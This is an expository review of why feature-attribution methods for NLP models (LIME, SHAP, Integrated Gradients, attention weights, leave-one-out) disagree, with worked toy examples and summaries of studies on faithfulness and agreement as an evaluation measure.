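How well LIME and attention agree with other methods varies between studies. In the LSTM that Krishna and colleagues tested, LIME correlates better with the other methods than KernelSHAP does, and they call it the method most aligned with the rest. In Aswani and Shetty's summarizers, LIME agrees least with the other methods. Attention agrees least in the BiLSTMs, but it belongs to the best-correlated pair in both summarizers. Aswani and Shetty score sentences while the other studies score words, and adding up the scores within a sentence may favor methods that spread credit over many words. Nobody has tested this by running the same methods on one model at both the word and sentence level.

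## The view that disagreement shows some methods to be wrong

If an attribution is supposed to describe the model's computation, the low correlations between methods look like evidence of error. The model computed its prediction in one particular way, so two conflicting accounts of that computation can't both be accurate. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) argue in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* that a trained model can have only one importance ranking for a decision, so disagreement implies that "at least one, if not all methods, do not produce faithful explanations".

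### From one model to one ranking

The argument has five steps:

1. A trained model computes a given prediction in one way.
2. There is therefore one correct ranking of the tokens by how much they mattered.
3. Each attribution method reports such a ranking.
4. Two different rankings of the same tokens cannot both be correct.
5. So when two methods disagree, at least one of them is unfaithful, and perhaps both are.

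The first step of the argument is sound, because once training has fixed the parameters, the same text produces the same numbers in every layer. Jukić and colleagues also address a possible confusion with the Rashomon effect, Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many different descriptions can fit the same data equally well. They accept that several explanations of a prediction may be plausible, but argue that only one can be faithful because there is only one model.

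The step from one computation to one ranking is less certain. The invented classifier for "the film was not bad" is a single known formula, yet "bad" scores +1 under leave-one-out and −0.5 as a Shapley value. No further fact about the classifier could settle which score is right. A defender of the argument can define "mattered", for instance as the effect of deleting a token from the full text. Then there is one correct ranking, and any method for estimating it can be wrong. But the argument needs such a definition, and the usual definition of faithfulness does not supply one.

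The third step is true of how people use the methods, but less so of the formulas. Jain and Wallace's gradient score measures how the output responds to a word while the attention weights stay fixed. An attention weight measures how much of a position's vector goes into a sum. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why language models use words they were told to avoid, calls attention a routing signal and warns against treating it as direct evidence of what information the model uses. In its experiments, the forbidden word received about 1.2% of the attention when the model obeyed and 1.1% when it did not. Still, practitioners usually assume that highlighted words drove the prediction, whichever method highlighted them.

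The fourth step seems too strict at first, since nobody expects two estimates to match exactly. But it also works with a margin of error. Suppose that a true ranking $t$ exists and that there are no ties. If methods $a$ and $b$ put two tokens in opposite orders, one of the methods must have that pair wrong. The share of pairs on which they disagree therefore cannot exceed the sum of their two error rates. The share of discordant pairs is $(1-\tau)/2$, so

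$$\tau(a,t) + \tau(b,t) \le 1 + \tau(a,b)$$

On DistilBERT's IMDb predictions, the mean tau between LIME and Integrated Gradients is 0.11. Their mean taus with the true ranking can therefore add up to at most 1.11, whatever that ranking is. At least one of them must have a mean tau of about 0.55 or less, and so put at least 22% of word pairs in the wrong order on average.

This is a strong result for an argument that doesn't require knowing the true ranking, but it doesn't identify the faulty method. One method could be perfect and the other nearly useless, both could be mediocre, or both could be unrelated to the true ranking.

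Krishna and colleagues offer a possible reason why methods might fail in different ways. They compared explanations on two tabular datasets, one about defendants' risk of reoffending and one about credit applicants. The methods disagreed at least as much when explaining a neural network as when explaining logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The researchers reason that a complex model is harder to approximate with a simple one, as LIME tries to do, and that its features' contributions are harder to separate. Methods may then produce "differently false explanations". The data are not text, but agreement also falls on text when a more complex model replaces a simpler one.

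Attribution methods would disagree more on complex models even if each calculated its own quantity perfectly. In a linear model with a baseline of zeros, gradient × input, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give each feature its coefficient times its value. Their results differ only when the output is nonlinear in a feature or when features interact. Stronger disagreement on complex models is therefore expected whether or not the methods are wrong, so it does not favor the view that they are.

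### The case against attention

Jain and Wallace had used much the same reasoning against attention in 2019. They expected the weights of a faithful attention explanation to correlate with other measures of importance, and different weights to lead to a different prediction. The correlations in their BiLSTM were weak.

To test the second property, they kept the trained model and replaced only its attention weights. They first shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering.

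Jain and Wallace's main example is a hostile film review. The original attention weights emphasize "waste", and the model gives a 0.01 probability that the review is positive. Substitute weights that emphasize "was" also give 0.01, and shuffling the weights typically changes the output by only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "both waste and was cannot simultaneously be responsible". For many other predictions, they also found very different weights that gave nearly the same output. The clearest exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic. A few words in their records strongly indicate the diagnosis, and moving attention away from those words did change the output.

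The argument about "waste" and "was" treats an attention weight on a position as a weight on the word there. In a BiLSTM, the vector at "was" can contain information from the whole review, so the model may still be using "waste" when the weight is on "was". Jain and Wallace suspect that this mixing occurs. The mixing supports their warning about highlighted words, but it leaves open whether the weights accurately show how much the model uses each vector.

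They also say that gradients and deletions should not count as ground truth. Both have a clear meaning within the model, but people can find them hard to interpret when the network is nonlinear. A low correlation between attention and gradients could therefore reflect a problem with the gradients. Their case rests mainly on the finding that attention disagrees with both gradients and leave-one-out, while those two agree much better with each other. This is in effect a majority vote, and its result depends on which methods are included and on the model. On DistilBERT, there is no such majority.

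Serrano and Smith reached a similar conclusion in 2019. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), they modified attention weights and found that the weights often failed to identify the internal vectors that mattered most to the prediction. This is also a perturbation test, but it acts on the same vectors that the weights multiply, so the mixing of information between words cannot explain the mismatch. The mismatch is therefore better evidence against attention than a low correlation with word-level scores.

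### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) challenged the experiments with substitute weights. They left the correlations aside, calling that part of the work "convincing".

Wiegreffe and Pinter first object that a model's attention weights aren't independent of its other parameters. Training fits all of them together, and Jain and Wallace cut that link when they put in weights that the model would never have computed. Jain and Wallace also searched for new weights separately for each text, which made it easier to find weights that barely changed the prediction. For an IMDb review of average length, the model combines 179 weighted vectors into a single score, so many sets of weights will give almost the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that people use attention as "an explanation; not the explanation", and that the existence of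 alternatives therefore proves little.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the models needed attention. Giving all words equal weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records. They dropped the two news datasets from further tests, because tests on a model that hardly needs its attention weights reveal little about whether attention explains predictions.

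In a fairer version of the experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model to give the same predictions as the first with attention weights as different as possible. This partly worked. On SST, the second model's weights were far from the first model's, and its F1 score was 0.823, compared with 0.831 for the first. But the differences in attention weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found.

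Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave various weights to a simpler model that reads each word separately. If the alternative weights were as good as the originals, they should have helped this model just as much. The table gives the model's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
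| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Second model, trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights do best on three datasets and nearly tie for first on anemia, so they contain information about which words are useful for the task. This doesn't show that the weights are faithful, because they could help a different model without describing how the LSTM used the words.

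Neither experiment produces two conflicting explanations of one computation. Jain and Wallace's substitute weights are not part of any computation the trained model performs by itself, and the second model has its own parameters, so it performs its own computation. The correlation test, which Wiegreffe and Pinter accept, does compare two explanations of the same prediction by the same model.

Wiegreffe and Pinter think that whether an explanation must be unique depends on its purpose. If it only has to be a plausible justification, a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, and people have to judge how convincing each is. If it has to identify the inputs responsible for the prediction, they consider the demand for uniqueness well defined and see value in Jain and Wallace's idea of testing alternatives. Their reply therefore limits what the substitute attention weights prove, but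 it doesn't refute the argument from disagreement when explanations are meant to be faithful.

### Agreement as evaluation

Researchers soon used the correlation test to promote new methods as well as criticize old ones. They changed how a model computes attention, or how they interpreted its weights, and treated a higher correlation with gradients or deletions as an improvement. Neely and colleagues called this practice "agreement as evaluation" and traced it to Jain and Wallace. One of their examples is *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, which reported a higher correlation with Integrated Gradients after training a BiLSTM to keep the vectors within a text distinct.

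Abnar and Zuidema judged attention rollout and attention flow by how well they agreed with other attribution methods. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, and compared attention in the last layer with blank-out scores on 2,000 test sentences. Raw attention had a Spearman correlation of 0.29 with those scores, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The correlations with input gradients were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow.

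Raw attention in the first layer did nearly as well as rollout in the last, with correlations of 0.69 with blank-out and 0.53 with gradients. A practitioner who judged methods only by agreement could therefore have used first-layer attention with little loss. Rollout's advantage over raw attention in the last layer also shrank on DistilBERT. On 100 SST-2 sentences, the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema still count this as a slight improvement, though all three values are close to zero.

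Subject-verb agreement provided some evidence besides the correlations. In a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets", the model should rely on "key" to choose a singular verb. In one sentence that the model got wrong, rollout and flow gave high scores to a noun that was not the subject, and changing that noun from plural to singular reversed the prediction. This is a more direct check than a correlation, but it covers only a few sentences.

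*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that Abnar and Zuidema did not use any benchmark that assigns relevance independently of the network. Words marked by human annotators would provide one, but they would test only whether an attribution is plausible to people, since the model may rely on other words. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) nonetheless cites Abnar and Zuidema's correlations in support of attention flow and applies the method to the decoder of a translation system, although they had analyzed only encoders.

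*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) used agreement to test sparse attention, which gives many positions a weight of exactly zero. Its supporters hoped that the few remaining positions would identify the words that mattered, but on IMDb the correlation between attention and importance scores fell as the weights became sparser. Meister and colleagues tentatively take this as a sign that sparse attention is less faithful. They also note that Treviso and Martins (2020) found sparsity helpful with a different measure, so the conclusion depends on which measure is used.

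In the same study, attention correlated notably better with the gradient importance of the internal vectors than with that of the input words. Each vector typically combined information from many words, so at least part of the error may come from assigning the attention weights to words.

Meister and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not rule attention out, because importance scores are not ground truth. They credit this point to Wiegreffe and Pinter, but it is closer to Jain and Wallace's own caveat.

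Attention may not be useful to people even when it correlates well with feature importance. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where this correlation is high, and asked whether showing people attention weights increased their trust in the model and reliance on it. They concluded from their experiments that attention still could not serve as an explanation. Trust is different from faithfulness, so this result doesn't show that the weights were wrong.

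### When agreement counts as evidence

If disagreement reveals error, agreement should make an explanation more credible. Jukić and colleagues defend agreement on these grounds as one test alongside others. They admit that the test assumes most methods are close to the truth, which they cannot verify.

Agreement between methods proves less than disagreement does. Two methods with a tau of 1 give the same ranking, but that ranking could be far from the true one. Agreement is evidence that the methods are right only if they would be unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose one word in a 100-word text matters most, and each of two methods finds it half the time and otherwise picks another word at random. If their errors are independent, then when they pick the same word, it is the right one about 99% of the time. If the second method repeats the first one's calculation, they always agree but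 are still right only half the time.

The pairs that agree best in practice, Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP, are close to the second case. In Jukić and colleagues' BiLSTM, DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP agree perfectly on all four datasets. The average tau over all pairs of methods in that model is 0.37 to 0.52, but it drops to about 0.14 to 0.37 without the two related pairs. Agreement also follows the formulas in Krishna and colleagues' tabular results. The plain gradient agrees strongly with SmoothGrad, its averaged version, and gradient × input agrees strongly with Integrated Gradients, which also multiplies by the input. Methods from different pairs disagree strongly, although all four use gradients.

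Methods with separate implementations can also share a blind spot. Imagine a classifier that lowers a review's score by one point if it contains "terrible", "awful" or both:

$$f(x) = -\min(1,\; x_{\text{terrible}} + x_{\text{awful}})$$

When both words are present, deleting either one doesn't change the score, and the gradient is zero for both. Leave-one-out and gradient × input therefore both give each word zero, even though the two words produced the whole score. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give each word −0.5. The agreement between gradients and leave-one-out that Jain and Wallace relied on could arise partly because both methods measure the effect of small changes to the full text.

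Agreement between LIME and Integrated Gradients is better corroboration, because the two methods calculate attributions in very different ways. Neely and colleagues found that they agreed closely on IMDb reviews with a BiLSTM, which shared code is unlikely to explain, but hardly agreed with DistilBERT as the model.

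## The view that the methods answer different questions

Many researchers hold that gradients, deletions, Shapley values and attention weights are different quantities, so their rankings can conflict even when every calculation is correct. They therefore reject the argument that disagreement implies error, because it assumes that all attribution methods estimate the same ranking. A model with only three words is enough to show that correctly calculated rankings can conflict.

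### Three words and two rankings

Suppose a classifier scores film reviews. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ equal 1 if the review contains "superb", "excellent" and "funny" respectively, and 0 if it does not. The score is

$$f = a + 0.9b - 0.9ab + 0.3c$$

"Superb" alone adds 1 and "excellent" alone adds 0.9, but together they add only 1 because the $-0.9ab$ term cancels the 0.9 from "excellent". "Funny" always adds 0.3, so a review with all three words scores 1.3.

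For gradient × input, the derivatives are $1 - 0.9b = 0.1$ for "superb", $0.9 - 0.9a = 0$ for "excellent" and 0.3 for "funny". Each variable equals 1, so these are also the scores.

Leave-one-out gives the same numbers. The score falls from 1.3 to 1.2 without "superb", stays at 1.3 without "excellent", and falls to 1.0 without "funny".

Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline of zeros, so all three variables equal $\alpha$ at fraction $\alpha$ of the path. The slope for "superb" is $1 - 0.9\alpha$, which averages 0.55. The slope for "excellent" is $0.9 - 0.9\alpha$, which averages 0.45, and the slope for "funny" is always 0.3.

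"Superb" adds 1 if it comes before "excellent" and 0.1 if it comes after. Each happens in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. "Excellent" adds 0.9 if it comes before "superb" and 0 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 0.45. "Funny" adds 0.3 in every order, so its Shapley value is 0.3.

| Method | superb | excellent | funny | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | funny, superb, excellent |
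| Leave-one-out | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | funny, superb, excellent |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.3 | superb, excellent, funny |
| Shapley values | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.3 | superb, excellent, funny |

The two rankings agree on the order of "superb" and "excellent" but reverse the other two pairs, so Kendall's tau is $(1-2)/3 = -0.33$. Every number is still correct by its own definition. Deleting "funny" lowers the score more than deleting any other single word, but "superb" gets the largest share of the 1.3-point difference between the review and an empty one.

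We could call either ranking the one faithful ranking that Jukić and colleagues have in mind, but we would only be choosing which question to answer.

Each side of the split also includes both a gradient method and a perturbation method. Gradient × input and leave-one-out describe how the model behaves near the full review, while Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also reflect how it behaves when much of the text is missing.

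Two networks can compute the same function with different attention weights. Suppose an early layer stores the number $a$ at the position of "superb", $0.9b(1-a)$ at "excellent" and $0.3c$ at "funny". These three numbers add up to $f$ for any combination of words. One network multiplies each number by 3 and gives each position an attention weight of 1/3. Another multiplies them by 10, 5 and 10/7 and uses weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Both networks output exactly $f$ for every review, but the attention weights rank the three words equally in the first network and put "funny" first and "superb" last in the second.

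The other scores in the example are the same for both networks because they depend only on $f$. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and think that attribution methods should have it. Attention weights lack it. This is a defect if they are meant to explain $f$, but not if they are meant to describe how a particular network computes $f$.

Trained networks can also succeed at the same task with different attention patterns. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) cites work by Wen and colleagues on transformers that learned to process nested brackets. A single layer's attention pattern could be nearly random and the model could still achieve high accuracy. This is a weaker result than showing that two networks with different attention patterns compute the same function.

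### Approximations over different neighborhoods

A more general account comes from Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, who show that eight popular methods all approximate the model with a linear function. The methods differ in the versions of the input that the approximation has to fit, called the neighborhood, and in how they measure the fit:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big]$$

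Here $x_0$ is the input, $\xi$ is a random change to it, $g$ is a linear function, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches the model $f$ on the changed input. The weights of the best $g$ are the attribution.

| Method | Versions of the input | What the linear function has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | tiny random changes in every direction | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | larger random changes in every direction | slopes |
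| Gradient × input | points close to the input on the line from zero | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | points all along the line from zero | slopes |
| LIME | masked copies, with more weight on those near the original | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | masked copies with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | copies with one feature removed | drops in output |

The eighth method, C-LIME, is a version of LIME that adds continuous noise, and it converges to the same explanation as SmoothGrad.

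Integrated Gradients shows how the equivalence works. The method looks at points $\xi x_0$, where $\xi$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The slope of the model with respect to $\xi$, split by feature, is $x_0$ times the gradient at that point. The fixed weights with the smallest average squared distance from these slopes are simply their average:

$$w = x_0 \odot \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\nabla f(\xi x_0)\big]$$

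The symbol $\odot$ means feature-by-feature multiplication. The formula is Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros. If $\xi$ ranges only over values very close to 1, the average becomes the gradient at the input, and the result is gradient × input. In the three-word example, the slope for "superb" is $1 - 0.9\xi$, so its score falls from 0.55 to 0.1 as the range of $\xi$ narrows toward 1.

Changing the neighborhood can also change how a single algorithm ranks the words. A simplified version of LIME, for example, keeps each word independently with probability $p$ and fits a linear function to the scores of the masked copies. For the three-word classifier, the coefficients are $1 - 0.9p$ for "superb", $0.9 - 0.9p$ for "excellent" and 0.3 for "funny".

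| Share of words kept | superb | excellent | funny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| 70% | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

"Funny" moves from third place to second and then to first. The model and the fitting procedure are the same in every row.

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighborhood, there is another on which its largest error is at least $d$. They prove this by choosing a new neighborhood that includes the input where the explanation's error is largest. That error is at least $d$ because no linear function has a smaller worst-case error.

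In the three-word example, a linear function cannot reproduce the $-0.9ab$ term. Whatever weights it uses, its errors on the four combinations of "superb" and "excellent", added with alternating signs, have a sum of absolute value 0.9. At least one of the four errors must therefore have an absolute value of 0.225 or more.

The theorem shows that no linear explanation of a nonlinear model fits everywhere. It doesn't show that the neighborhoods used in practice must conflict, because the proof can place the second neighborhood wherever the explanation fails. Han and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They changed the features each method ranked least important and measured how much the prediction moved. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient ×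 input did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A test can therefore favor methods that use the same kind of change as the test, though these results are for tabular data and may not carry over to text.

Some methods are still better than others under this framework. Han and colleagues ask whether a method recovers the model when the model is linear. With continuous inputs, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad return the model's coefficients, while Integrated Gradients and the masking methods return the coefficients multiplied by the inputs. Han and colleagues recommend additive-noise methods for continuous data and masking methods for binary data, and say none of the existing methods suits other discrete data.

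Text can fit more than one of those categories, because a token is a discrete choice from a vocabulary, its embedding is continuous, and its presence or absence is binary. Users of the framework would first have to decide which of these to explain.

The framework also has gaps. Occlusion fits only because the linear function approximates drops in output instead of the output itself. DeepLIFT doesn't fit, because it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. The eight methods don't include attention explanations.

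### The choices behind an attribution

Sarpong and Commey use a broader scheme that also covers DeepLIFT. They identify five choices that define a local attribution, although not every method involves all of them.

| Choice | What it determines | Methods that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | what it means for a feature to be absent | SHAP, KernelSHAP |
| Reference | what the input is compared with | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP |
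| Path | how the reference changes into the input | Integrated Gradients and its variants |
| Perturbation distribution | which altered inputs count as nearby | LIME, occlusion |
| Conservation rule | what quantity passes back through the network | DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation |

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, so that the total stays the same.

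Sarpong and Commey illustrate the effect of the baseline with $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.5 when the baseline is (0, 0). With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ changes along the path. In the three-word example, a baseline review that already contains "superb" reduces the score of "excellent" from 0.45 to 0.

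The value function is less visible but can matter as much. The Shapley calculation above replaced absent words with fixed reference values, but averaging the model's output over real texts that contain the remaining words can give different scores.

Suppose half of all reviews contain both "superb" and "excellent", the other half contain neither, and half of each group contain "funny". With the averaging approach, seeing either "superb" or "excellent" reveals that the other is also there, so whichever is added first raises the expected score by 0.5 and the other adds nothing. The Shapley values are then 0.25 for "superb", 0.25 for "excellent" and 0.15 for "funny", although the classifier weights "superb" and "excellent" differently. These scores reflect the data as well as the model, so they are the wrong choice for someone who only wants to know what the model would do with an unusual text.

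Sarpong and Commey go too far in concluding that disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. The leave-one-out score for "superb" is 0.1 and its Shapley value is 0.55 because another word in the review has much the same effect on the prediction. If the classifier just added up the contributions of its words, the two scores would be equal. The disagreement therefore reveals something about the model, though it isn't evidence of a mistake.

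### What attention weights measure

Attention is the clearest case of methods measuring different things, since attention weights were not designed as attributions. Lopardo and colleagues make the comparison exact for a classifier with a single attention layer. Their model has several heads, but the results are easier to read for one head, where the output is

$$f = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t$$

The attention weight of token $t$ is $\alpha_t$, and $s_t$ is the number the final layer computes from that token's value vector, the content that attention passes on. An attention explanation reports $\alpha_t$ but not $s_t$.

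The gradient with respect to the token's embedding is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_t} = \alpha_t\big[u + (s_t - f)\,k\big]$$

The vector $u$ describes how the output responds to the content of an embedding, and $k$ describes how the embedding affects its own attention score. The formula therefore accounts for how changing a token alters both what it contributes and how much attention it gets. The vectors $u$ and $k$ are the same for every token.

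If the calculation holds the attention weights fixed, the $k$ term drops out, and the gradient norm ranks the tokens exactly as attention does. Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed in their gradient score. That probably helps explain why gradients and attention correlated well in their averaging model, which also processes each word separately.

For LIME, Lopardo and colleagues derive an approximation that holds for long texts without repeated words:

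$$\phi_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\big(\alpha_t s_t - \alpha_t^{\text{unk}} s_t^{\text{unk}}\big)$$

The terms marked "unk" are the attention weight and contribution at the same position when unknown-word markers replace the text, so LIME compares a token's actual contribution with a marker's.

Suppose one word has an attention weight of 0.6 and a contribution $s$ of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.3 and a contribution of −2. Suppose also that the markers contribute nothing. Attention ranks the first word higher. LIME gives the words 0.09 and −0.9, so it ranks the second word higher and shows that this word lowers the score. In a sentiment example from the paper, all the methods give "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient × input mark it as negative. Attention ranks "popular" first.

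Lopardo and colleagues prefer gradients and LIME because both account for what happens after the attention step. Their formulas explain the disagreement without assuming a mistake in any calculation, but they cover only a single layer with no further nonlinear steps. In a deeper model, approximation errors can accumulate.

Bastings and Filippova had made a similar argument without the mathematics in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. An attention weight describes one point in the computation, where the vectors may already combine information from several words. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion trace each input word's effect all the way to the output. They consider it a coincidence that attention also provides one number per word.

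Proponents of this view also distinguish sensitivity from saliency. The gradient norm measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if a word's embedding changed. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients measure saliency, which is how much the actual word contributed to the output. A model can be very sensitive at a position where the current word contributes little, so the two kinds of score can disagree even though both use gradients.

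This version of the view doesn't justify the usual use of attention. Bastings and Filippova observe that papers on attention usually try to identify the words that mattered most to a prediction, usually for a developer who needs faithfulness. They find no argument for attention weights for that purpose. The answer may change for a different purpose and user. They cite Strout and colleagues (2019), who found that attention trained with human supervision helped people finish a task faster than random or unsupervised attention did.

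### One ideal ranking or several

Neely and colleagues object to evaluating attribution methods by how well they agree, because doing so assumes that there is one ideal ranking of tokens. They suggest that a ranking may capture only a narrow part of a model's behavior, so several different rankings could be good. If so, comparing methods with one another can make them look worse than they are.

Their main example is a pair of sentences in which two words together create a contradiction. Annotators may have no good way to decide which of the two is more important. They may also have no good way to rank the remaining words in a film review after marking the few strongly positive or negative ones.

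This is better evidence about plausibility than about faithfulness. People's uncertainty about how to rank the words doesn't show that the model has several correct rankings. The three-word example is stronger support, because nothing about that model is uncertain and two well-defined rankings still conflict.

### When the model writes its own input

Text generation adds further choices. A language model writes one token at a time and reads its earlier tokens before writing the next. The tokens it has already written are therefore both outputs and inputs. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that an attribution in this setting has no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies five things:

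- the score to explain, such as a logit or a probability;
- what stays fixed during the calculation;
- the output to explain, such as one token or a whole answer;
- the process that generates the text;
- the features that may receive credit.

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely. If only the prompt can receive credit, "black" receives the most. Both results are correct, but only the second shows which English word "noir" translates.

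Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for mistaking one of these explanations for the other. For instance, a developer may want to know why a summary contains an invented fact. An attribution over all earlier tokens assigns most of the credit to the summary's own words, so the developer concludes that the source document played no part. But a sentence in the document may still have led the model to invent the fact. To check, the developer needs an attribution that holds the summary fixed and assigns credit only to the document.

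Nguyen measured how much these choices matter on 120 short-answer questions, using OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Integrated Gradients gave 29% of the total credit, ignoring signs, to tokens the model had already generated and 25% to the question. When Nguyen allowed only the prompt to receive credit, the new ranking of prompt tokens had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and the two rankings shared just over half of their top five tokens.

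Changing the score had a similar effect. The rankings for a predicted token's logit and for the logarithm of its probability had a correlation of 0.57. For the probability and its logarithm, the correlation was only 0.47. These two rankings differ because Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path, and the probability gives more weight to points where the predicted token is already likely. Gradient × input would rank the input tokens identically for both scores, because their gradients are proportional at any single point.

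Some of these changes may be numerical error. The scores from Integrated Gradients should add up to the change in output, but in Nguyen's experiments the gap was typically about half of that change even with 200 steps, mainly because the model switched between subnetworks along the path. When Nguyen fixed the choice of subnetworks, the typical gap fell to 17%. The rankings therefore show that the setup matters, but not exactly how much of the change comes from asking a different question.

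### Whether any method could still be wrong

If every method is right by its own definition, no result can count against any of them. Even a method that scored words by their alphabetical order would be correct. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) raises a related concern, that a single local explanation of a complex model provides no information about its decision function unless we assume that the function is simple or that the explanation stays stable for nearby inputs. The paper also expresses doubt that such methods in their current form could be appropriate under the EU's AI Act.

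The three-word example shows why extra assumptions matter. The linear model $0.9 + 0.1a + 0.3c$ would produce the same leave-one-out scores of 0.1, 0 and 0.3, and the same score of 1.3 for the full review. In that model "superb" and "excellent" hardly matter, while in the original they account for most of the score.

Defenders of the view can reply that a score is testable once someone states which question it answers. For example, someone who claims that the scores predict how far the output falls when words are deleted can add them up to predict the effect of deleting several words. The table compares those predictions with the actual drops.

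| Words deleted | Actual drop | Leave-one-out | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| excellent | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| funny | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| superb and excellent | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| all three | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

Leave-one-out is right for single deletions but badly wrong when both redundant words are deleted. Shapley values are wrong for two of the single deletions but right in the last two rows. Both methods computed their scores correctly, but either can still be wrong for a particular purpose. A score based on alphabetical order would be wrong in nearly every row.

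A method can also estimate its own target poorly. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both estimate Shapley values, yet they barely agree in Neely and colleagues' DistilBERT results. The argument from disagreement works here because the two methods are not answering different questions. By the inequality in the previous section, at least one of them must have a mean tau of 0.59 or less with the true Shapley ranking, and on SST-2 the limit is 0.52.

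Nguyen proposes a general rule that tests should change only the features that may receive credit, keep everything else fixed, and measure the same score that the attribution explains. If the attribution concerns a whole answer, the test should measure the probability of the original answer, because a test that let the model write a new one would address a different question.

On OLMoE, deleting tokens in the order given by Integrated Gradients worked better than random order for 91% of the generated tokens, and adding tokens in that order worked better for 78%. The rankings therefore contained useful information, even though the scores did not add up properly. Random order is an easy baseline to beat, however.

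The view that the methods answer different questions merely excuses their disagreement unless its proponents specify which question each method answers and what result would count against the method's answer.

| Method | Question | Evidence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | How strongly does the output respond to a tiny change in this word's embedding? | A tiny change has a different effect |
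| Leave-one-out | How much does the output fall if only this word disappears? | Deleting the word has a different effect |
| Integrated Gradients | How much of the change from the baseline to the text comes from this word along a straight path? | The scores don't add up, or change with more steps |
| KernelSHAP | How much does this word add on average when words arrive in random order? | More samples change the scores |
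| LIME | How much does this word's presence add in the best linear fit to nearby masked copies? | The fit fails on new masked copies |
| Raw attention | How much of the vector at this position goes into the weighted sum? | The model used a different weight |

Some of these questions are closer than others to what people want to know. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing a word, an edit that anyone could make. The question behind Integrated Gradients is hard to state without the formula, and few users have a reason to ask about a path through embeddings that match no real text. Raw attention weights answer their own question almost by definition, but that question is about vectors rather than words.

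A method may answer a clear question that is not the one the user needs answered. If either of two false claims would be enough for a filter to flag a post, leave-one-out correctly gives each a score of zero, but a moderator who has to explain the flag needs to find both.

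## How much of the disagreement comes from the way it is scored

### Words that hardly matter

Some of the low correlations may come from the measure itself. Most words in a text are unimportant, and Kendall's tau is sensitive to their order, which is nearly arbitrary.

Jukić and colleagues show the effect with invented scores for a seven-word sentence.

| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
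|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Method B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

Both methods score "great" far above the other six words but rank those six in opposite orders. The six pairs that include "great" are concordant and the other 15 are discordant, so Kendall's tau is $(6-15)/21 = -0.43$, while Pearson's $r$ is 0.99.

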